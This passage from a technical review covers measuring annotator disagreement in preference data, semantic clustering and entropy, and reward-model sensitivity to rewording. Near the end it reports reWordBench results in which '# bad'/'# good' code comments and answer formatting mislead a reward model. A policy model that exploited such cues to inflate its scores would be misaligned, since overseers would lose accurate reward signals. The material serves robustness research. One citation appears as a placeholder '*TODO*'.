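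Xu and colleagues assume that most annotators share the common ranking and click carefully, so only a few need a δ or a γ. Ghafouri and colleagues found no distinct group of inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, where their inconsistency ratio varied continuously across annotators. The ratio is a doubtful measure of consistency, but this result does not support the idea that removing a few bad annotators would leave only genuine disagreement.

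### Letting people decline to choose

If people can press a "no preference" button, the share who press it gives α, and the share who pick A minus the share who pick B gives μ. These shares can't determine τ, because nobody in either of the first two populations in the table would press the button. Repeating the comparison isn't enough to determine α, because wavering people and indifferent people change their forced votes equally often. Using both methods determines all three numbers.

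A single abstain button combines different reactions. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", like those Christiano and colleagues offered, would show how common each is. Offering a way to abstain both times people are asked also shows whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether frequent abstainers lean toward A or B when they do choose.

All this assumes that people press the tie button whenever they have no preference. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and that those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. It interprets this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. If so, α partly measures how readily people declare ties.

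Training also has to make use of the ties. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and its standard loss can't handle ties, as *TODO* (2024) points out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) instead uses the Davidson model, which extends Bradley–Terry by giving ties a probability of their own. If d is the score gap, the chances of A, a tie and B are in the proportion

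e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2),

where ν controls how common ties are.

This model uses ties, but as with Bradley–Terry, d moves toward zero both when all annotators report a tie and when they split evenly. If ν is the same for the whole dataset, the model predicts the same share of ties in both cases, so a developer who wants to tell them apart has to keep the original counts.

### Choosing among three answers

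Researchers may also want to know which groups of people exist and what each group wants. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that only the weights differ between people. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights. If the score gap between two answers is x for one half, it is −x for the other. The halves choose the first answer with probabilities σ(x) and σ(−x), which sum to 1, so every pair of answers is expected to split the vote 50/50. Any other population divided equally between opposite weights would produce the same split, so one comparison per person can't identify the groups, however many people take part.

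Asking each person to pick a favorite from three answers can distinguish disagreement about candor from indifference to it, even when pairwise win rates can't. Suppose the question about the friend's partner has a third answer, C, "Only if they ask you." The candor ratings of A, C and B are 1, 0 and −1, and half the people give candor a weight of 3 while the other half give it −3. In pairs, each answer wins half the time, just as it would if nobody cared about candor. When people choose among all three, A and B get about 47.6% each and C only 4.7%, but if nobody cared about candor, each would get a third.

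The general theorem comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. It requires answers that vary enough in every feature, weights that are unrelated to which questions a person sees, and a distribution of weights without very heavy tails. It also requires each person to choose according to the logistic formula. This assumption is important because a crowd of identical people who waver between A and B and dislike C would produce the same 48/5/48 result, and the assumption rules such people out. Asking each person the same question again would reveal the wavering. Saravanan and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, with repeats showing that lasting differences exist and richer choices then describing them.

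Many varied comparisons from each person would also reveal that person's weights. But the number needed grows with the number of features, and Chidambaram and colleagues consider collecting that many impractical for realistic reward models.

One experiment compared three-way choices with pairs, using simulated users who each made one choice. Each user had one of three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. A method that sorts users into groups and trains a model for each group reached 58% accuracy on both opposite personalities with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. On the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices (63% against 65%). Models trained with the true groups reached 71% to 77%, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap. A separate test used eleven wordings of each survey question, but it can't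 show how rewording affects people because the simulated users answered according to their country's poll results whatever the wording.

### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues also turn their three numbers into a decision rule. If α is above a threshold, the developer should ask further questions. If α is low and τ is high, the developer should personalize, and if both are low, average the disagreement away. Let Q be the number of pairs, Γ the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, and δ the acceptable chance of any mistake. The following numbers per pair are sufficient:

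- (32/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) people who judge the pair twice
- (128/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) single forced votes
- (2/Γ²) · log(6Q/δ) votes with a "no preference" button

For a single pair with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means about 15,300 people asked twice, 61,300 single votes and 960 votes with the button. These sample sizes are for worst-case guarantees, and rough estimates need far fewer. If the overall direction is already well known, asking 100 people twice will usually give τ to within 0.2, but that is still many more people than the four annotators per pair in MultiPref. With so few votes, the simplest estimate of τ is too low on average, by (1 − μ²)/n for n single votes, or up to 0.25 when n is 4. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes this bias.

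A developer who only wants the average τ of a dataset can spread the repeats across many pairs. One repeat on each of 1,000 pairs gives a good estimate of the average, though it gives almost no information about any single pair.

All of Saravanan and colleagues' tests are synthetic. In the main one, they simulated 360 pairs with 512 forced votes each, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with the button. The forced votes alone gave the right decision for a third of the pairs, no better than guessing, and only repeats and the button together could recover all three kinds of decision. The simulated values of τ were 0.02 and 0.35, on either side of a threshold of 0.15. Even with 64 repeats, the standard error is about 0.12, so some pairs would still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The simulated annotators also follow the theorem's assumptions exactly, so the tests check the mathematics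 but not whether people behave this way.

### Asking again in new words

Repeating a comparison can show that an annotator's preference is stable, but not why. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ can reflect lasting values but also different readings of the task or different standards for judging. It can also reflect a steady taste in wording. Suppose annotators repeatedly compare the brisk answer A with the gentle B′. Someone who believes in candor picks A every time, and so does someone who just likes brisk answers. The second person might be equally happy with a brisk answer that says "stay out of it", but repeating the same comparison can't reveal that.

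The same person could instead judge the pair again in new words. The analysis of this design below is this reference's own extension of Saravanan and colleagues' result, and it has no test on real annotators behind it. Start with several rewordings of each answer, and draw one for A and one for B at random. If w is the resulting combination, person z's average response can be written as

m(z,w) = μ + a(z) + b(w) + c(z,w).

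Here a(z) is how far the person leans toward A's message across all wordings, b(w) is how far this wording moves everyone, and c(z,w) is this person's own reaction to this wording. Each term averages to zero.

In an identical repeat, both a and c stay the same, so the covariance between the two judgments across people is Var(a) + Var(c). The shared shift b does not contribute because it is equal for everyone. In a reworded repeat, a stays the same but c is drawn again, so the covariance is only Var(a). Subtracting the second covariance from the first gives Var(c), the variance due to persistent disagreement that depends on wording.

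Take the friend question again, and suppose that μ is 0.2 under every wording, so that b is zero.

| Who judges | Share of disagreements | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two different people | 0.48 | 0 |
| The same person, identical wording | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| The same person, new wording | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Each covariance is twice the difference between 0.48 and the rate in its row. The persistent disagreement τ is therefore 0.80, of which 0.40 is about meaning and 0.40 about wording. A forced vote has a total variance of 1 − μ² = 0.96, which leaves 0.16 for response noise.

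These numbers could come from a population in which everyone votes with their current leaning 96% of the time. Half of them lean the same way in every wording. The other half's leaning depends on the wording, so their leaning in one version doesn't predict their leaning in the next. On reworded repeats, people in the first half contradict themselves 8% of the time and those in the second half 48% of the time, which averages to 28%. On identical repeats, the two halves would look equally convinced.

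The 0.40 for wording can include both style preferences and paraphrase variation, which only the same people's answers to other questions can separate.

The results also depend on how the researcher pairs the wordings. If both answers become gentle at the same time, a person who likes brisk answers has no reason to switch. But if there are only two versions, A with B′ and then A′ with B, that person switches every time, and the covariance falls below Var(a). Drawing several wordings separately for each answer reduces this problem. If some wordings shift everyone's votes, the researcher should also subtract each wording's average vote before calculating the covariances, because the shared shift would otherwise inflate the difference between the two kinds of repeat.

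### The same idea in psychometrics

Psychologists have long separated sources of variation in test scores in this way. In 1972, Cronbach and colleagues set out *generalizability theory*, which divides the variance of scores into parts that come from the people tested, the conditions of testing, and combinations of the two. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tasks and raters as samples from larger sets, because the aim is to generalize beyond those in the study. The wordings in the reworded-repeat design are also a sample from a larger set. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) varies the wording of the prompt in this way, with language models as the raters.

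The theory also explains why researchers need identical repeats as well as reworded ones. If each person judges each wording only once, researchers can't separate their reaction to the wording from noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) has the same limitation in essay scoring and treats the two together as residual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) avoids it for survey questions by using people's answers from two occasions. It counts the part of a person's unusual answer to an item that recurs on the second occasion as signal.

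In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Of the variance from random factors, 29.1% came from some annotators giving higher ratings overall and 22.9% from their different reactions to particular sentences. Another 32.6% was residual. The residual would also include any disagreement over which model's emojis suited a given sentence, which can't be distinguished from noise without repeated ratings.

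Generalizability theory can also show how best to spend a fixed number of questions. To learn where one person stands on the message, a researcher could average that person's votes over n wordings, with one vote for each. The share of variance in this average that reflects the person's stable view of the message is

Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(c)/n + noise/n).

In the example, a single vote gives 0.42 and four votes in four different wordings give 0.74. Four votes in the same wording give only 0.48, because repetition reduces the noise but not the reaction to that wording. A researcher who knows the three variances should therefore vary the wording instead of repeating it.

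### When the assumptions fail

Memory is probably the most serious problem. People who recognize a pair may repeat their old answer to seem consistent, which makes random answers look like stable preferences. Memory also distorts the comparison between identical and paraphrased repeats, since people recognize identical text more easily. Suppose wording affects nobody, and people would contradict themselves on 28% of repeats of either kind. If they recognize half of the identical pairs and copy their old answers, the rate for identical pairs drops to 14%. The calculation would then wrongly attribute a variance of 0.28 to wording.

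A longer gap between sessions reduces this risk but gives people more time to change their minds. A real change of view lowers both covariances and counts as response noise. If identical and reworded repeats have the same delay, most of this effect cancels when one covariance is subtracted from the other. When people answer twice in one sitting, a passing mood can affect both answers and look like a lasting preference.

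The rewordings may also change the meaning. If some readers take a gentler version of "tell them" to mean only hinting, those readers may switch for a good reason, but the calculation will attribute their switch to wording. PluriHarms' two reactor requests show how easily this can happen. A separate group of people could check each rewording against the original, but the checkers may disagree about whether the meaning is the same.

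## Deciding by machine whether two texts say the same thing

A researcher can check a few dozen rewordings by hand, but not the roughly 20,000 answers in MultiPref. For large collections, researchers use *semantic clustering*, which sorts texts into groups that say the same thing. It has four steps:

1. Collect the texts, for example ten answers to one question.
2. Test pairs of texts for equivalence.
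3. Form groups from the pairs that pass.
4. Count how many texts are in each group.

The software will make differences in wording look like disagreement if it treats paraphrases as different, and it will leave real disagreement uncounted if it merges texts that differ in meaning.

Many of these tools come from work on detecting language models' errors. A model is probably guessing if its answers to a repeated question differ in meaning, but probably not if they differ only in wording. Much of the evidence on how well the tools work therefore concerns short factual answers, not advice or opinions.

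### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a set of items is spread over categories. It is zero when every item is in the same category and reaches its maximum, log k, when the items are spread evenly over k categories. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed using meanings as the categories. If p(s) is the probability that a model produces the exact text s, the probability of a cluster c is

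p(c) = sum of p(s) over all texts s in c,

and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over clusters.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) if each wording counts as a separate answer. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33 nats.

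Some companies don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to sentences, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) includes a version that replaces p(c) with the share of collected texts in each cluster. This version also works for texts that people write, since nobody can look up the probability that a person would write a particular sentence.

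Suppose ten people answer the question about the friend's partner, all in different words. Six of them say to tell the friend, three say to keep quiet, and one says to speak only if asked. By wording, there are ten categories with one text each, and the entropy is log 10 = 2.30 nats. By meaning, it is

−(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.3 · log 0.3 + 0.1 · log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

The other 1.40 nats are differences in wording within the groups. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, give the general rule for such a split. If i is an answer's intent, meaning the point it makes, and r is its full text, then

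H(r) = H(i) + H(r | i) − H(i | r).

The last term is zero when the text leaves no doubt about the intent, as in this example. When a text could belong to more than one group, the entropies of meaning and phrasing no longer add up to the total.

Semantic entropy doesn't measure persistent disagreement, because it would be 0.90 whether the ten people held firm views or were all unsure.

As printed, Kuhn and colleagues' original formula for estimating semantic entropy from samples averages −log p(c) over the clusters, giving each cluster equal weight. In the example this comes to 1.34 instead of 0.90, because the single "only if asked" counts as much as the six answers in favor of telling. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticized the 2023 paper for introducing the measure without proper theoretical grounding. Farquhar and colleagues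 weight each cluster by its probability, which gives the right value.

### Meanings that nobody happened to write

Ten texts may not include every meaning. Suppose there are five meanings, and the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The rarest would appear 0.88 times on average in ten texts, so it would often be absent. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared entropies from ten answers with entropies from a hundred and found that the usual calculation underestimates entropy.

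McCabe and colleagues borrow a solution from ecologists, who have the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The share of texts whose meaning occurs only once estimates the chance that the next text will have a new meaning, which is one in ten in the friend example. A standard correction based on this estimate raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues' own variant also uses the strength of the matches between texts, and it came closer to the hundred-answer value than the uncorrected calculation did for all five models and four datasets they tried. It can't remove the bias altogether, because no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general (*SENECA*, 2026).

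Annotators' reasons will usually number fewer than ten per pair. MultiPref, for example, has four annotators per pair. If 10% of people hold a particular reason, there is a 66% chance that none of four randomly chosen annotators holds it.

The correction also assumes that the clusters are right. If the equivalence test wrongly splits paraphrases, the entropy may be too high instead of too low, and a correction for unseen meanings will raise it further.

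### Four ways to test a pair

**Embedding similarity.** Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers, and Ghafouri and colleagues used them to find similar prompts. Two texts count as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold. This is fast because the embedding model processes each text only once, but similarity mostly reflects topic and vocabulary. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, for example by replacing "Paris" with "Madrid". The original and contradictory answers had an average similarity of 0.91. Opposite advice, such as "Tell your friend" and "Don't tell your friend", can also share nearly all its words, so an embedding test can easily merge the two sides of a disagreement that researchers want to measure.

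**Entailment in both directions.** One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that entail each other mean the same thing, at least for simple statements. To test for this, Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained on natural language inference and gave it the question along with each answer, because an answer like "Paris" makes no claim on its own. Farquhar and colleagues mostly asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer entails the other.

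This test is better suited to negation, because a model can label "tell them" and "don't tell them" as a contradiction. It handles extra detail less well. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the other way round. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where their method separated such answers and treated the model as uncertain. Hoche and colleagues found that entailment models gave an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

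Answers A and A′ from the friend example would probably fail too, because A′ adds that the conversation is hard and nothing in A implies this. A strict test separates two texts that most people would call the same advice. For short answers about people's lives, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule to require entailment in only one direction, with no contradiction in either. That rule would match A with A′, but it would also match "Tell them" with "Tell them, and then end the friendship if they don't listen."

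Researchers can instead train a classifier to reproduce human judgments. For *NoveltyBench*, a test of how varied language models' answers are, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) labeled 1,100 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as equivalent, even though they don't mean exactly the same thing.

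This definition, called functional equivalence, makes sense for counting ideas. For preference data, however, it assumes that most differences in tone, style and length are trivial. Someone who always wants the brisk answer would disagree, and with this classifier their style preference would look like paraphrase variation.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder without human labels of equivalence. They sampled many answers to factual questions and had a language model mark each one as correct or incorrect. The encoder learned to place correct answers to the same question close together, since they must agree, and to place incorrect answers far from correct ones. Replacing the usual equivalence tests with this encoder improved existing methods for detecting wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. But this way of making training data only works for questions that have a correct answer,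 which rules out questions like "Should I tell a friend I dislike their partner?"

A language model can label each text's attributes in a fixed form, and software can then group the texts by their labels instead of comparing them in pairs. Ahmed and colleagues had a model summarize the intent of every assistant reply in a preference dataset as keywords. They used the keywords to train a model to decide what to say before how to say it, but the same keywords could also be used to group answers.

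Whether two texts count as the same then depends on which attributes the researcher chooses to label. If texts are labeled by recommendation, "stay out of it" and "you'll lose the friend" belong together because both advise silence, but labeling by reason would separate them. Labeling attributes makes the researcher's decision visible, whereas an embedding threshold hides it. But free keywords bring back the original problem, since synonyms such as "honesty" and "candor" would also need to be merged.

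### How often the tests match people

| Test | Texts | Match with human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment both ways (Kuhn and colleagues) | Short answers to trivia questions | 92.7% |
| The same | Short answers about a passage | About 95% |
| The same | Answers sampled at a high temperature, many of them nonsensical | 61% |
| Entailment both ways (McCabe and colleagues) | Answers to questions with several correct answers | 85% |
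| Embedding similarity, best and worst cutoff (McCabe and colleagues) | The same | 82% and 66% |
| Trained classifier (*NoveltyBench*) | Answers to open-ended requests | 79% |
| Six entailment models (Tan and colleagues) | Steps in solving practical problems | 47% to 78% |

These percentages come from different texts and different definitions of equivalence, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They still suggest that the task gets harder as answers become longer and less factual.

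The last row comes from *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026). Three people judged 55 pairs of steps from solutions to problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. The majority found entailment in 26 pairs and none in 29, so always answering "no" would have been right 52.7% of the time. Two of the six models scored exactly that, and a third scored lower. The best model reached 78.1%, but with 55 pairs the true figure could be about eleven points higher or lower. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Cohen's κ, ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, so some of the model answers counted as errors are on pairs where people also disagreed.

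*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained another classifier on the *NoveltyBench* labels. It reached 78% on 100 held-out pairs and beat GPT-4o and o1-mini, which received only a written instruction. Both are 2024 models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The unusual definition may also explain the classifier's advantage, since the classifier could learn from a thousand examples what the labelers meant by "benefit".

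Ahmed and colleagues found that semantic entropy was similar when they used different language models as judges. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but several models can make the same mistake.

### From matching pairs to groups

In theory, equivalence is transitive: if text 1 means the same as text 2, and text 2 the same as text 3, then 1 and 3 also mean the same. Real tests break this rule. Consider four pieces of advice:

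1. "Tell your friend you dislike their partner."
2. "Tell your friend you have concerns about their partner."
3. "Ask your friend how things are going with their partner."
4. "Leave it to your friend to bring up their partner."

Suppose a test accepts each neighboring pair of the four texts as near enough, but no other pair. One way to group the texts is by *connected components*, which puts texts together if they match directly or through a chain of other matches. This puts all four texts in one group with an entropy of zero, although the first tells the reader to speak up and the last tells them not to.

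Kuhn and colleagues instead use *greedy assignment*. The program compares each text in turn with the first member of every existing group. The text joins a group if it finds a match and starts a new one if it doesn't. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, this produces two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. If text 2 comes first, it matches both 1 and 3, and the groups become {1, 2, 3} and {4}, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter but say it caused no noticeable problem with their short answers. *NoveltyBench* compares each new text with a random member of each group, so its result can vary even when the order stays the same.

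For large collections, connected components are riskier than greedy assignment because a single false link merges two groups. If 50 annotators give one reason and 50 give another, there are 2,500 pairs with one text from each group. If the test wrongly accepts one such pair in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link is 92%. With greedy assignment, the same error usually misplaces one text.

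Missed matches do more harm to greedy assignment. If a test independently misses one true match in five, the procedure will sort ten paraphrases of one answer into about two groups on average, and a reader would see a division of opinion that doesn't exist.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which considers all the pairwise judgments at once and looks for groups with many matches inside and few between them, so one false link has little influence. But the program has to compare every pair. For 1,000 written reasons, that means 499,500 pairs and almost a million entailment checks, since each pair needs two. An encoder like the one Hoche and colleagues trained processes each text once and then only compares lists of numbers.

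### Clustering answers and prompts

Clustering candidate answers can find pairs like A and A′ before annotators see them. A developer might leave such pairs out, or keep some to measure paraphrase variation. Clustering can also show how many different answers a model gives, which researchers use to compare a model's variety before and after training. Tan and colleagues point out that high semantic entropy, meaning a wide spread of meanings, may signal error when a question has one right answer but can reflect a wider range of ideas in open-ended tasks.

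Length is the main obstacle. Answers in preference data often run to hundreds of words, and two long answers almost never entail each other completely. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. They had a language model break each biography into single factual claims and write questions that each claim might answer. They then collected several new answers to each question and clustered those short answers. The method worked better than their baselines, but most of its errors came from the question-writing step, which sometimes produced questions that missed the point of the claim. Advice is even harder to break down this way, because its order and emphasis may matter as much as its claims.

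Prompts need a different definition of equivalence because a request is neither true nor false, so one request can't entail another. A workable test is whether a good answer to one prompt would also be a good answer to the other. Another is to turn each request into a statement about what the user wants, then check whether the statements entail each other. Similarity alone is unreliable, as the two reactor requests in PluriHarms show.

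### Clustering reasons and public statements

Annotators' written reasons are often fragments, such as "not your business" and "stay out of it". The first states a fact and the second gives an instruction, so a strict entailment test may treat them as different reasons. Rewriting each fragment as a full sentence helps, such as "The annotator prefers B because the relationship is the friend's own affair." But a language model doing the rewriting may add a reason the annotator never had.

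People also give several reasons at once. The explanation "it's their life, and you'd lose the friend" belongs in two groups, but the formula for semantic entropy puts each text in exactly one. It is better to split such explanations and then report what share of annotators mentioned each reason. Counting the split pieces would give more weight to people who write more.

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, a 2025 paper by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, looks for the reasons behind annotators' choices without asking them to write any. The method breaks down the difference between the embeddings of two competing answers into a small number of recurring features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how each one affects people's choices. Reddit users, for example, tended to favor jokes and informality, while annotators in PRISM tended to dislike them. These features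 correlate with choices across many pairs, but they don't show that a particular annotator chose an answer because of them. The method may also overlook the difference between "tell" and "don't tell" if it barely changes the embedding.

Public consultations have had to deal with duplicates for longer. On Polis, an online platform for large consultations, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Anthropic removed duplicates and combined similar ideas before training a model on the resulting principles.

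Merging also affected how much influence each idea had in training. The training method, Constitutional AI, picks a principle at random each time it needs one, so an idea that stays on the list in three wordings has three times the influence it would have in one. Merging too much reduces the influence of the ideas combined, and may produce a sentence that no participant voted on.

Polis groups people by their votes, which can also be used to check a merger without relying on the text. If two statements are interchangeable to the participants, the same people should agree with both. Suppose 70% agree with each statement but only 50% agree with both. Then 40% agree with one and not the other, and merging the statements would hide this. Some of those people may have voted inconsistently, so the check works best when a few statements are repeated word for word to show how often that happens.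 Matching votes also don't prove that two statements mean the same thing, because most people would agree with both "AI should be honest" and "AI should be polite".

### Loaded words and movable thresholds

The rules "An AI should not censor political posts" and "An AI should not remove political posts" differ in meaning, although a machine could reasonably merge them because both seem to rule out the same behavior. "Censor" implies that the removal is wrong, so someone who thinks that deleting false claims about an election isn't censorship can accept the first rule and reject the second.

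Tests that do well on factual questions may do worse here. Hoche and colleagues designed their encoder to ignore differences in wording and respond only to the fact that answers the question. That suits questions about a date or a capital city, but in a political statement it may remove the part that people disagree about. However, a test that treats every loaded term as a difference in meaning counts one proposal several times, under the names that its supporters and opponents use.

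Thresholds cause a more mechanical problem. Suppose the four pieces of advice above have similarities of 0.88 between the first and second, 0.84 between the second and third, and 0.80 between the third and fourth, with lower values for all other pairs. Using connected components, the number of views depends entirely on the cutoff:

| Similarity needed for a match | Groups | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
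| 0.90 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1.39 |
| 0.86 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 1.04 |
| 0.82 | {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 0.56 |
| 0.78 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but McCabe and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real answers. They used an embedding method that also links neighbors of neighbors, and compared its groups with a person's. They scored the match on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no relation. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.27 as they raised the allowed distance between neighbors from 0.05 to 0.15. The strictest setting did about as well as entailment, which scored between 0.64 and 0.72, but they needed the human labels to tell which setting was best.

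Fixing the number of groups in advance doesn't solve this. Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, sorted chatbot replies into 20 embedding clusters and calculated the entropy of their distribution across the clusters. Across eight chatbot settings, this entropy correlated at 0.81 with people's judgments of variety, compared with 0.35 for a common measure based on distinct word sequences, so it can rank chatbots by variety. But one cluster contained both "You're welcome" and "What's up?", which don't mean the same thing, and with 20 clusters the method can't separate more than 20 views.

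A researcher who reports that the public holds seven views on a question should also report the number of views found at a stricter and a looser similarity threshold. Having several people label a few hundred pairs of texts from the same collection would show which threshold comes closest to human judgment and how often people disagree about whether two texts say the same thing.

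## Training reward models to score rewordings alike

Finding the rewordings in a dataset helps only if a reward model should treat them differently from other pairs, and it isn't obvious that it should. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three parts:

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ.

Yₚ is the behavior people truly prefer, such as accuracy. Yₛ is a shallow feature, such as a particular word, that happens to accompany the preferred answers but plays no part in anyone's judgment. Yₙ is linguistic variance, the different ways of saying the same thing. In this account, Yₙ slows learning because the model needs more examples to find Yₚ, but it does not bias what the model learns.

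To train models that describe images, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct the false parts of a description instead of ranking two descriptions, so the original and corrected versions shared most of their wording. After training on about 1,400 examples, the model included invented objects in 21.9% of its answers, down from 33.6%. A rival model trained on 10,000 examples had a rate of 37.7%, but it started from a different base model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of shared wording.

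The claim about bias is close to true by definition. A phrase that tends to appear in preferred answers counts as Yₛ, or as Yₚ if people like it, so Yₙ contains only wording unrelated to the votes. Such wording can't bias an average over unlimited data. But in a real dataset, many phrases will appear more often in the preferred answers by chance, and a reward model can learn to score them highly.

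Random errors also do more harm once a policy is optimized for high scores. Suppose a policy writes 64 equally good rewordings of one answer, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed. The top-scoring rewording is then the one with the largest upward error, and its score will be, on average, about 2.3 standard deviations too high. If a phrase mistakenly raises the score in the same way on many prompts, the policy can learn to use it everywhere.

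One possible way to score rewordings alike is to discretize the scores, or round them to a few levels. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses the term oversensitivity for giving different scores to equally good answers, and proposes measuring it separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad. Benchmarks that only check whether the better answer scores higher can't detect oversensitivity.

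### How much rewording changes a verdict

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measures how much reward models depend on wording. It starts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A reward model should score the better answer higher. *reWordBench* alters these texts in 28 ways. Some changes follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side. Others imitate changes found in practice, such as typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular domains, for example by renaming variables in code.

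Not every change preserves the meaning exactly, and quotation marks around an answer might be a fair reason to like it less. The team therefore applied most changes to both answers and checked whether the better one still won. They tested ten leading models from late 2024, seven that give each answer a score and three that read both answers and name the better one. These are the results for one popular scoring model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

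| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors (neighboring keys) in 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 90% | 75% |
| Swapping the format of correct and incorrect math answers | 95% | 73% |
| Adding "# bad" to correct code and "# good" to incorrect code | 93% | 22% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the comments in the code misled the model almost completely. The math result comes from an accident in RewardBench, where correct answers always appear in a box and incorrect ones under a heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, so the 22-point drop suggests that the model learned to prefer the box, a preference that belongs to Yₛ in the RLHF-V decomposition.

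The paraphrase result is harder to interpret. Surprisingly, paraphrasing lowered the score by 16 points and typing errors by only 4. The reward model may depend heavily on exact phrasing, but the paraphraser may also have changed which answer was better, for instance by tidying up a clumsy one. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand. Scores also fell for other models. InternLM2, with 20 billion parameters, dropped from 88% to 80%, and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model dropped from 83% to 68%, so larger models aren't necessarily less sensitive to paraphrasing.

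### A penalty for unequal scores

Wu and colleagues then tried to train a steadier reward model. They used HelpSteer2, where annotators score each answer, and had a language model write a paraphrase ỹ of every answer y. If x is the prompt, s the annotators' score and r the reward model's score, the loss on each answer is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term pulls the model's score toward the annotators' score. The second, a *regularizer*, penalizes any difference between the answer and its paraphrase. The team set its weight α to 10. They compared this with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another answer with the same score:

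(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)².

Both losses are zero when both texts get the score s, but they penalize errors differently. Suppose s is 3. If the model gives both texts 3.5, the loss is 0.25 with the regularizer and 0.5 with augmentation. If it gives the answer 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, the loss is 10.25 with the regularizer and still 0.5 with augmentation. The regularizer thus penalizes inconsistent errors far more than consistent ones. But it may also lead the model to give all answers similar scores, since that keeps the penalty low too.

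In each cell below, the first number is for a standard reward model and the second is for the regularized one. Chat Hard contains conversations where the answers differ subtly.

| Test set | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy after all changes | Points lost to paraphrase alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% | 5.0, 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% | 6.6, 6.4 |
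| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% | 11.8, 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% | 4.9, 5.5 |

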